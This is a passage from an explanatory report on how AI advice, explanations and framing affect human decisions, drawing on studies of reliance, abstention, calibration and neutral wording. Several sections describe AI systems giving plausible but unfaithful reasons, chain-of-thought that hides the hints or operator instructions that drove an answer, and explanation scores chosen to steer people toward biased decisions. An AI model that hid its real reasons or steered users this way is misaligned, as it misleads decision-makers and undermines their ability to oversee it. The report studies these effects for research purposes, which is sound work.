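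Accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of errors people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 laypeople whether a given theme was present in a set of words. They measured separately how well people could tell present themes from absent ones and how much evidence people required before saying yes. For example, one person might detect 69% of real themes and wrongly report 31% of absent ones, while another detects 50% and wrongly reports 16%. Both tell the cases apart about equally well, and if half the themes are real, they are right 69% and 67% of the time, but the second person misses more real themes and makes fewer false reports.

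Participants were about equally accurate with and without AI, but those who got recommendations required less evidence to say yes. Those who could explore evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people with no AI. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent the shift. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and it would matter if saying yes meant identifying a suspect. But people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so recommendations moved participants closer to a neutral standard. Whether that is harmful depends on whether a wrong yes or a wrong no is worse.

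Evaluative AI is also limited for preference-sensitive decisions because, by Miller's own assessment, it doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters. The evidence can also mislead. For one house in Le and colleagues' experiment, it pointed to the wrong price band, and every participant followed it.

### Staying silent or speaking second

An AI can also recommend an action in some cases and give no advice in others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before the AI responded. Some participants always got advice. For others, the AI withheld advice on two decisions, and the instructions explained that it gave recommendations when its input would be beneficial.

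On the last two decisions, everyone got advice. Among people who considered themselves financially expert, 53.3% of answers changed to match the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, acceptance was 68.1% if it had sometimes given no advice and 73.4% if it had always advised, which was not a significant difference. The two groups' responses differed significantly.

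The silences were random, so they gave people no reason to trust the remaining advice more. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect among self-rated experts to the effort that silence saved them. The explanation that the AI spoke only when it could help may also have contributed. When the AI stayed silent for other participants, it recommended a different, equally sound option to people in the always-advise group, which may have annoyed the confident ones. Whatever the cause, an AI that favours one option could become more persuasive by occasionally staying silent.

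A process constraint can instead require people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this and similar measures slightly reduced overreliance but didn't significantly improve performance. Participants also liked these measures least. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who answered first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

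People can anchor on their own first answer as well as on an AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two studies of decisions under time pressure. In one, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's incorrect prediction, which they had seen first. In the other, they stayed closer to their own initial answer. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined cases where 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. Their odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after adjusting for who was right.

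Holding on to a first answer leads to worse decisions when the AI's answer is more accurate. This is less of a problem for questions of value, which the AI can't answer more correctly than the person deciding. Before reading a memo on screening, an official could write down how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one death, and leave the AI to estimate how many false alarms and prevented deaths to expect. None of these experiments tested this approach, but it would keep most of the protection without asking the official to guess at facts.

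### Whose decision is it?

Even good recommendations might weaken a person's ownership of a decision. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that a decision belongs to someone when it expresses that person's value judgments. In Zeiser's example, a recruiter who cares about diversity, team spirit and specialist skills uses an AI to recommend candidates. She can't tell how the AI weighs experience against education, or how it takes diversity into account. If she follows its recommendation, the choice reflects values she hasn't endorsed and is therefore less her own, even if the candidate is excellent. Zeiser distinguishes owning a decision from taking the blame for it, since a manager can take the blame for somebody else's decision.

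In the crisis-line trial, people showed no detectable bias without AI, but biased instructions led them to treat callers differently by race and religion. The bias in their decisions came from the model, and many of them would presumably have rejected it if they had noticed it.

But people rely on other people's judgments all the time, as Zeiser acknowledges. A doctor who follows a clinical guideline hasn't examined every value judgment behind it, yet few would deny that the treatment decision is the doctor's. The sepsis physicians who changed part of a recommendation were also using their own judgment. And who owns the decision may not always matter much. A patient in an emergency probably cares more about getting the right treatment than about whose values the choice reflects.

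The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive advice also fits the argument poorly. Zeiser points out that descriptive systems contain value judgments too, such as what to measure and which data to use. A flag for violence reflects a choice about how much risk deserves a warning. A recommendation, in turn, can follow from the user's own values. Suppose the official tells the AI that one prevented death justifies up to 150 false alarms. Screening causes 100, so a recommendation to fund it applies the official's own standard, as long as cost and other harms don't change the answer.

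Zeiser's other remedies are therefore more promising than a ban on recommendations. The AI could reveal the values behind its advice so the user can accept or reject them, or it could let the user set them. Asking people whether a decision feels like their own is an unreliable check, since about half of the analysts in the coin-flip study felt that their recommendation was their own.

### The cost of overruling

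A decision-maker may also follow a recommendation because rejecting it is risky. Clinicians in Mastrianni et al.'s study worried that going against the AI could lead to legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them, and one trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of disagreeing with it in a real emergency.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this mathematically. Suppose a judge must release or jail a defendant. Jailing someone who would have caused no harm costs *c*₁, and releasing someone who goes on to offend costs *c*₂. The judge should release the defendant if the probability of an offence is no higher than

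*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is 3, that threshold is 25%. Now suppose that the algorithm recommends jail, and that the judge would face extra blame, *d*, if a defendant released against its advice offended. The threshold becomes

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*).

With *d* at 2, it falls to about 17%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after considering everything, including the algorithm's recommendation, would release the defendant in the first case and jail the same defendant in the second. The judge's belief is the same in both cases, so better evidence or clearer wording wouldn't remove the distortion.

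McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often give the recommendation that is hard to overrule, and should sometimes report uncertainty instead of making a recommendation. Withholding a recommendation loses information, but it frees the judge to use what only the judge has learned, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. An institution could instead lower *d* directly, for instance by protecting staff who record a reasonable ground for disagreeing.

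The model also applies to descriptive advice, because people can read a high risk score as an instruction. Participants in the crisis-line trial could ignore a flag without explaining why. If a real emergency service made its staff justify every decision not to send police to a flagged call, the flag would probably work much more like an order.

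## Do explanations help people judge AI advice or only make it more convincing?

Explanations can help people judge AI advice, mainly when checking the reasons takes much less effort than working out the answer. In most experiments, though, explanations either made little difference or made people agree with the AI more often without helping them catch its mistakes.

The argument for requiring explanations is that they could help people catch bad advice. An official who reads only "fund the programme" can accept or refuse it, but one who also sees the reasons might notice that a reason is false or irrelevant. If explanations help in this way, people who get them should accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice, but if explanations only persuade, people should accept more of both. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these effects, because agreeing more often with an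 AI that is usually right improves accuracy even if people are no better at judging its advice.

### The early experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that participants would gain little by blindly agreeing with it. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a prep book for the US law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either a highlighted passage in the review or a short written argument for the logic question.

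On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone in any of the tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's errors there without help.

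Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed nine cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 US hospital clinicians, about half of whom received explanations with the AI's predictions, according to The Hospitalist. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. Yet University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how those explanations showed that the biased model used irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians didn't use this evidence to reject the model's advice, perhaps because they didn't know how to read the explanations.

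Other explanations had almost no effect in either direction. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without one, and by 85 when it came with a list of the factors that most influenced it. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice, so user ratings are a poor test here too. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%,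 which was not a significant further gain.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If understanding an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and trust the AI. The earlier results therefore may not mean that people simply don't think about explanations.

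The study tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. A maze that size is hard to solve, but tracing a coloured line through it is fairly easy. Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) did no better than giving no explanation. In an exploratory version seen by only 15 people, the line changed colour after going through a wall, and none of them accepted the AI's wrong answers.

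Overreliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right exit, checking adds an average of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate and 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the high rate. It is not very surprising that people wouldn't study a large maze at the low rate.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because people need no expertise to see an error. Some claims in a screening memo are almost as easy to check. If the AI puts the relevant row of the fact box beside the claim that screening prevents one death per 1,000, the official can check it in seconds. The AI can show nothing comparable for the claim that preventing one death is worth 100 false alarms.

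### Results from 2026

The pattern from the early experiments mostly holds with better models. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

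Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. Seeing these verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. It affected people's decisions only when the two verdicts agreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though the experimenters had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed.

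Going from the plainest display to the fullest, acceptance of right advice rose by 9.6 points and rejection of wrong advice fell by 8.4. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and people keep behaving this way, accuracy changes by

9.6*a* − 8.4(1 − *a*) percentage points.

When *a* is 0.75, people's accuracy rises by 5.1 points, from 61.8% to 66.9%. When *a* is below about 0.47, the same display would make people less accurate. Even 66.9% is lower than the 75% a participant would have scored by agreeing with the AI every time.

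Explanations did better in a trial with radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. GPT-4 gave some of them a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and others step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just a diagnosis.

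Part of this gain may have come from better advice, because prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with that prompt and 15 with the plain one. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the AI's output, but not when they looked only at cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format. The figures on wrong diagnoses don't really support their conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% when they didn't. It is hard to tell with only four or five wrong diagnoses in each format, but most of the benefit probably came from cases in which the AI was right.

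#### Explanations compared with evidence

People might judge AI advice better by reading the evidence itself than by reading the AI's account of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as its construction used. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was wrong half the time. Participants could use its verdict or ask for more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used.

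| Group | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| No reasons | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were not significant. Explanations reduced how much people read, but participants still named the documents more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. Some used the documents and the explanation together, and one wrote that explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic.

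Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. It does suggest people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. Only three of the 208 participants opened none, whereas in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. Easy access to evidence may also explain why the reasons for the verdict did no clear harm in this experiment. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites, people who read ChatGPT's explanations became less accurate when its answer was wrong.

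Results in the wider literature are about as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Explanations and other interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Explanations chosen to steer

The designers of all these experiments wanted to inform people, but someone who wants a particular decision can choose an explanation to encourage it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) automated this choice for four tasks: predicting a person's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic language.

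The explanations gave each feature of a case a score for how much it had moved the AI towards its answer. Li and Yin first recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to different scores, and trained a small neural network to predict those responses. They then used the network to search for scores that would lead a person to the decision they wanted. The search started from random numbers and did not use the AI whose recommendation the scores were supposed to explain. The main restriction was that the scores had to add up in favour of that recommendation.

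Even when an explanation's numbers must add up to the AI's prediction, many different explanations are possible. Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend. One explanation might give +0.6 for earlier offences, −0.2 for age and −0.1 for the current charge. Another might give +0.1, +0.3 and −0.1 for the same factors. Both add up to +0.3, but a reader who thinks earlier offences matter much more than age will find the first more convincing.

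Li and Yin aimed to make people predict reoffending for Black defendants and not for white ones, and had similar aims in the other tasks. All participants in a task saw predictions from the same AI. On one of two measures, the manipulated explanation scores made people's errors significantly more unequal between groups in three tasks, and the result for toxic language was borderline. Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as ones from standard methods.

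Li and Yin then used the same technique to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be correct, and accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. Judging the explanations only by these results would overlook two problems. The scores still didn't show why the AI had made its recommendation, and whoever chose the target could have chosen a worse one.

Steering is also possible with genuine scores. Researchers have several respectable methods for scoring features, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes that they often conflict on the same prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two. One removes a feature and measures how much the output changes. The other, based on *Shapley values*, averages what a feature adds across different combinations of the other features.

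Suppose a model rejects any loan applicant who has a low income or lives in a certain postcode, and one applicant has both. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other still leads to rejection, so a method that scores features by removing them one at a time gives both a score of 0. The Shapley method adds the features one at a time, in each possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes. Whichever feature is added first causes the rejection and the second changes nothing, so each scores ½. A lender who would rather not discuss postcodes can report the scores of 0 without saying anything false.

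### Does the explanation give the real reason?

Sun distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from faithful ones. In the coin-flip study, the agent gave plausible reasons for its preferred measure, but they were not faithful because the coin had picked the measure.

Language models often write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a question twice, the second time with a misleading hint in the prompt. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. For example, if a hint changed 50 answers and the chain of thought mentioned it in 20 of those cases, the disclosure rate would be 40%.

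*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns this idea into two conditions. The written reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, and it must be necessary, meaning that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. Reasoning can look sufficient without being necessary, as when a model takes its answer straight from the prompt and writes a good argument to justify it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models often failed the hint test by following a hint without mentioning it. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), written reasoning is also often unfaithful in natural settings, where nobody has planted a hint. How faithful it is depends on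 the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that can't solve a long calculation in one step has to write down the intermediate results, where a reader can see them. This may offer less protection for advice on a preference-sensitive decision. A model instructed to favour screening doesn't need difficult reasoning to comply, so the instruction can shape the memo without appearing in it. The official may also see only the finished memo, and one of the studies that *Lie to Me* describes found that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output.

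A good result on a hint test also covers only the influences that testers thought to include. A model's explanations might acknowledge every planted hint and still omit a habit from training that nobody suspected.

### How the AI presents its own reliability

People also judge advice by how reliable the AI seems, which can depend on how its record is worded. Describing the same record as "80% correct" or "20% wrong" is an example of equivalence framing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested both wordings on students who sorted images of invented tissue samples with an AI's help. A third group got no figure.

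The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples. On the last five of those, students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than students given no figure (*p* = 0.022), while students who had read "80% correct" did not (*p* = 0.262). The direct comparison between the two wordings showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.997), although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song also found no difference between the wordings, though either figure made people more cautious. These results are some evidence for giving people a figure, but little for preferring one wording. In a later experiment, students who got a general warning still made more errors with the AI than others made without it.

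A more basic weakness of an overall error rate is that people can't tell from it which recommendations to doubt. Students who weren't given the rate estimated it at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, and still followed the AI's bad advice. All 10 of the AI's errors were on one type of sample, which it got wrong every time.

A confidence level for each recommendation can help people judge AI advice if it is *calibrated*, meaning that recommendations given with 70% confidence, for example, are right about 70% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review model's raw confidence scores because they matched its accuracy poorly. After the correction, the model misclassified 7 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lower and only 1 of the 25 where it was higher.

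People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it doesn't indicate accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet participants used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. An uncalibrated AI could therefore steer people just by sounding sure. Expressing doubt can help to some extent. Warren and colleagues cite other research finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduce overreliance, but their own longer explanations of uncertainty confused some readers.

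Merely getting an answer from an AI may make people overconfident. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, although the advice was usually wrong. People gave more incorrect answers and felt more confident in them. Rewarding accuracy helped, but people still said "I don't know" much less often than without AI.

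Length might also make advice seem more reliable. In the radiology trial, the plain diagnosis took about 63 words, and a third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, took about 209. Radiologists who saw the list were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. But when the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in the plain format. Length can't be the only reason, because the step-by-step reasoning was nearly as long, at 189 words, and didn't have this effect. A limit on length alone would have ruled out the step-by-step reasoning, which was the best format, as well as the list, which was the worst.

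### Four possible explanation constraints

This evidence suggests four requirements, which for the screening memo would look roughly like this:

- *Faithful*: the reasons include whatever drove the recommendation.
- *Checkable*: the evidence for each factual claim is next to it, in a form the official can verify much faster than redoing the analysis.
- *Contrastive*: the memo gives the best case for the other option and says what would change the recommendation.
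- *Calibrated*: the AI's stated confidence in each estimate matches how often such estimates turn out to be right.

The checkable constraint has the best experimental support. The maze studies show that making advice easier to check can reduce overreliance, and the fact-checking study shows that people will open evidence when it is in front of them. The constraint is also consistent with many of the failures, since a list of important features doesn't make a sepsis dose any easier to verify. Readers can still check badly. Warren and colleagues left out the sources of their documents, and some participants trusted a document more because it contained statistics. A memo can also pass every check while leaving out the facts that favour the other side.

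Only the faithful constraint would require the memo to mention an operator's instruction to favour screening, but the evidence that mentioning it would improve decisions is weak. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see that the biased model was using irrelevant features, and seeing this didn't help them. A sentence such as "the supplier instructed this system to favour screening" is much easier to understand than a highlighted scan, so it might work better, but none of these experiments tested one. An official can't tell from one memo whether its reasons are faithful. Somebody with access to the system would have to test it, for example by removing the instruction and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

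Contrastive explanations have mixed results. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate overall, since a reason to doubt the AI did not necessarily tell them the right answer. The radiologists' list of five diagnoses gave reasons for alternatives but still led them to follow wrong suggestions. Tests of presenting evidence for and against each option, without a recommendation, also produced conflicting results. All of these tasks had correct answers. For a decision that depends on values, the official mainly needs to know the case for each option, so the other side's best case may be worth including even if it never improves measured accuracy.

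The most relevant result for calibration is that, in Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, showing confidence alone did about as well as showing it with an explanation. Calibration is also fairly easy to test when the outcomes eventually become known, but it applies only to the factual parts of the memo. If an AI is 90% confident that screening prevents between zero and two deaths per 1,000 people, later trials can show whether estimates like that were right nine times in ten. No later result will show whether the same confidence was too high for a recommendation that the official fund the programme.

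## Why is neutral framing hard to define?

Neutral framing is hard to define because nobody can write a recommendation without making choices that affect the reader, and the facts alone don't determine those choices. The usual definitions of neutrality each work for some decisions and fail for others. Observing what people decide often doesn't show which wording was fair, because the same decisions can be consistent with opposite views about that.

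### Trying to write the neutral memo

A writer trying to be fair could start by deleting the recommendation and the relative percentages from the two screening memos. The remaining figures are that, per 1,000 people over ten years, there are 5 deaths without screening, and 4 deaths and 100 false alarms with it.

Counts per 1,000 are a sensible unit because readers understand them better than percentages, but the official is deciding for a whole country. If 2 million people take part, screening prevents 2,000 deaths and causes 200,000 false alarms. "One in 1,000" makes the benefit seem negligible and "2,000 deaths" makes it seem urgent, though both describe the same rate. The writer could print both, but would then have to choose which to put first.

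Either count also needs a time span. False alarms begin with the first round of tests, while most of the deaths that screening prevents would have happened years later. A five-year figure would therefore make screening look worse, while a lifetime figure would probably make it look better but would depend on projections. Using the period the trials covered is a reasonable fix, but it doesn't settle what to compare screening with.

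"Screening prevents one death per 1,000" takes a country without screening as its reference point. If the country already has a programme and the official is considering closing it, the natural wording is that closure would cause one extra death per 1,000. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so the two wordings could lead to different decisions. Showing the death rates side by side, as 5 per 1,000 without screening and 4 per 1,000 with it, avoids both "prevents" and "causes".

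Somebody still has to choose which options get a column. With two columns, the official chooses between screening everybody and screening nobody. A third could cover screening only people at high risk, and a fourth could show what the same money would achieve if the health service spent it on treatment. The decision looks narrower than it is without these options, but adding them gives the official more to read, and adding a much more expensive one might make the original programme look moderate.

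Choosing the rows raises the same difficulty. The writer could give false alarms one row or list worry, repeat scans and biopsies separately, which makes the harm look larger although the same people suffer it. A single row for all harms would hide the difference between two anxious weeks and an operation. In the mammography fact box, deaths from breast cancer fell from 5 to 4 per 1,000, while deaths from any cancer stayed at 22. Giving only the breast cancer figure suggests that screening saves lives, and giving only the figure for all cancers suggests that it doesn't. The figure for all cancers isn't necessarily fairer, because a change of 1 in 1,000 is harder to detect among 22 deaths than among 5.

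Including both rows is probably right, but one has to come first. Putting the most serious outcome first would favour deaths, while putting the most common outcome first would favour false alarms. Even alphabetical order, which sounds arbitrary enough to be fair, would always put deaths before false alarms in English-language memos.

### The argument that influence is unavoidable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a well-known argument on choices like these. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

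1. Somebody has to arrange the food in some order.
2. Any order will affect what some customers choose.
3. The director therefore can't avoid influencing them.
4. She can choose the order that she thinks is best for customers, choose at random, or choose the order that will do them most harm.
5. Hardly anyone would defend the last two, so she should choose what she thinks is best for them.

Evidence from pension plans supports the second premise. In one company that Thaler and Sunstein cite, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employees had to opt out instead of opting in. In their view, requiring everyone to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because that is also an arrangement. It led to more enrolment than opting in and less than opting out, and some employees would have preferred not to have to choose.

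The first three steps apply well to the screening memo, because an AI system has to put either deaths or false alarms first. But these steps show only that some influence is unavoidable. The system doesn't have to call the false alarms "frightening" or leave out the death rate among people who aren't screened.

The last step is weaker for a memo than for a cafeteria because it assumes that the director knows what is good for her customers. She might know this if the choice is between fruit and dessert, but in a preference-sensitive decision the AI can't presume that one option is better for the decision-maker. A random order is then less absurd than Thaler and Sunstein make it sound. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, also point out that paternalism doesn't follow from the inevitability of influence, since the director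 could randomise the layout or just maximise profits.

Critics add that unavoidable influences can differ morally. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a reply by Hausman and Welch, who accept that people's choices may be just as flawed when no one shapes them, but argue that deliberately shaping a choice still imposes one agent's will on another. On this view, it matters whether a memo puts deaths first out of habit or because the operator sells screening equipment.

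Ivanković and Moles think this distinction matters much less once the person in charge can predict each arrangement's effects. They imagine Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who knows roughly what customers will choose under every layout, including the one she inherited. Even if she keeps that layout, she knows what it will promote. Naïve Bill understands the effect of only one arrangement and could have left his new idea untried. A customer who dislikes being steered can fairly complain about Bill. The customer can't fault Carolyn merely for choosing a layout with its effects in mind, but she is still responsible for what it promotes.

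A developer that has tested memo formats on thousands of users is in Carolyn's position and can't defend an order by saying that nobody chose it. That seems right, but this standard could also reward developers for not measuring the effects of their formats. Few formats have such predictable effects, either. The earlier evidence suggests that a developer could foresee the effect of a default or a relative risk figure, but often not that of a small change in wording.

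Even when it applies, the argument doesn't determine which layout to choose. Ivanković and Moles say this explicitly and doubt that randomising always solves the problem. They find it hard to imagine a doctor choosing at random how to frame a diagnosis for a patient who has come for help. An AI system could easily randomise, and the slants would cancel out across many officials, but each official would still read only one version.

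### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that responding to wording is often not a mistake, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. Two logically equivalent statements are *information equivalent* only if the listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "20% mortality" and "80% survival" are logically equivalent but often not information equivalent, because speakers don't choose between them at random.

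In one of their experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had one with five black sides and one white. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice, so that some fell mostly on the rarer colour. When each colour had come up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36% did if black was the more common colour. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

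A listener can work backwards from this. Suppose she thinks the two dice equally likely and hears that black came up three times out of six. By Bayes's rule, the probability that black was the rarer colour is

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 70%.

If she hears instead that white came up three times, and everyone who didn't mention black mentioned white, the probability is

0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 21%.

Both sentences are true of the same six rolls, and she is right to draw different conclusions from them.

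Listeners do seem to pick up such clues. In another experiment, researchers gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants set out the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Follow-up questions showed that they didn't know what the experiment was about.

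Choice of words can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie had people read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, with the same share of successful projects in both cases. People were much more likely to report the success rate when the team was brilliant, so the wording worked as an implicit recommendation. Similarly, if a patient doesn't know how dangerous a treatment usually is and the doctor gives its mortality rate, the patient has some reason to think the rate is high.

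The evidence is weaker for choices between a sure thing and a gamble, as in the disease problem, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much information leaks there. In an unpublished experiment, they gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. 81% of those who preferred the sure option described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee that initially thought both preferences equally likely should therefore put the probability that the speaker preferred the sure option at 63% after hearing "saved" and 27% after hearing "die". But participants mostly used both words to describe the gamble, unlike in the original problem. Inferences like these also justify only some response to wording, and don't show that people respond by the right amount.

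#### What a fixed wording would change

If a form constraint requires every AI memo to report deaths, the system reports deaths whether the rate is unusually high or unusually low, so readers can no longer infer from the wording which it is. The constraint also stops an operator from making an implicit recommendation by switching between reporting deaths and reporting survival.

A reader who doesn't know about the rule may still take the word "deaths" as a warning. Leong (2018) found that when speakers and listeners were in competition, speakers stopped choosing frames according to the reference point, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames. Officials might adjust in the same way, but only if somebody tells them that the wording is fixed or that the operator has a stake in the decision.

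The rule would also remove a useful clue about whether 5 deaths in 1,000 is a lot. The memo could replace that clue with the death rate for another disease, but the writer would have to choose the disease, and 5 in 1,000 looks large beside a rare cancer and small beside heart disease.

### Definitions that fail on hard cases

Giving each side equal space is the simplest definition of neutrality, and it is easy to check, but it misleads readers when the evidence is lopsided. In the ten-findings example, three findings favoured option A and seven favoured B, so the probability that A was better was about 16%. A memo with three findings from each side would lead a reader who took it at face value to put that probability at 50%. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "both-sidesism", treating less credible views as equally valid.

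Equal space also depends on how the writer counts the sides. If the options are yearly screening, screening every three years and no screening, equal space for each gives screening two thirds of the memo.

Matching expert consensus avoids false balance. If nearly all specialists agree that screening prevents about one death per 1,000, the memo should report that figure and mention dissent only briefly. But specialists have no special authority on whether preventing one death is worth 100 false alarms. They might agree about that too, perhaps because doctors who treat the disease see more of the people who die of it than of those who had a false alarm. A memo that adopted their view would present a profession's values as a factual finding.

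A definition based on the official's own values would avoid this. A framing would be neutral if it led officials to choose what they would choose if fully informed. Thaler and Sunstein similarly identify inferior choices as those people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. But nobody can observe what an official would choose if fully informed. That choice may also depend on the frame, because full information still has to be presented in some order and in some words. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* criticises the related practice of judging people's choices against their supposed "true" preferences.

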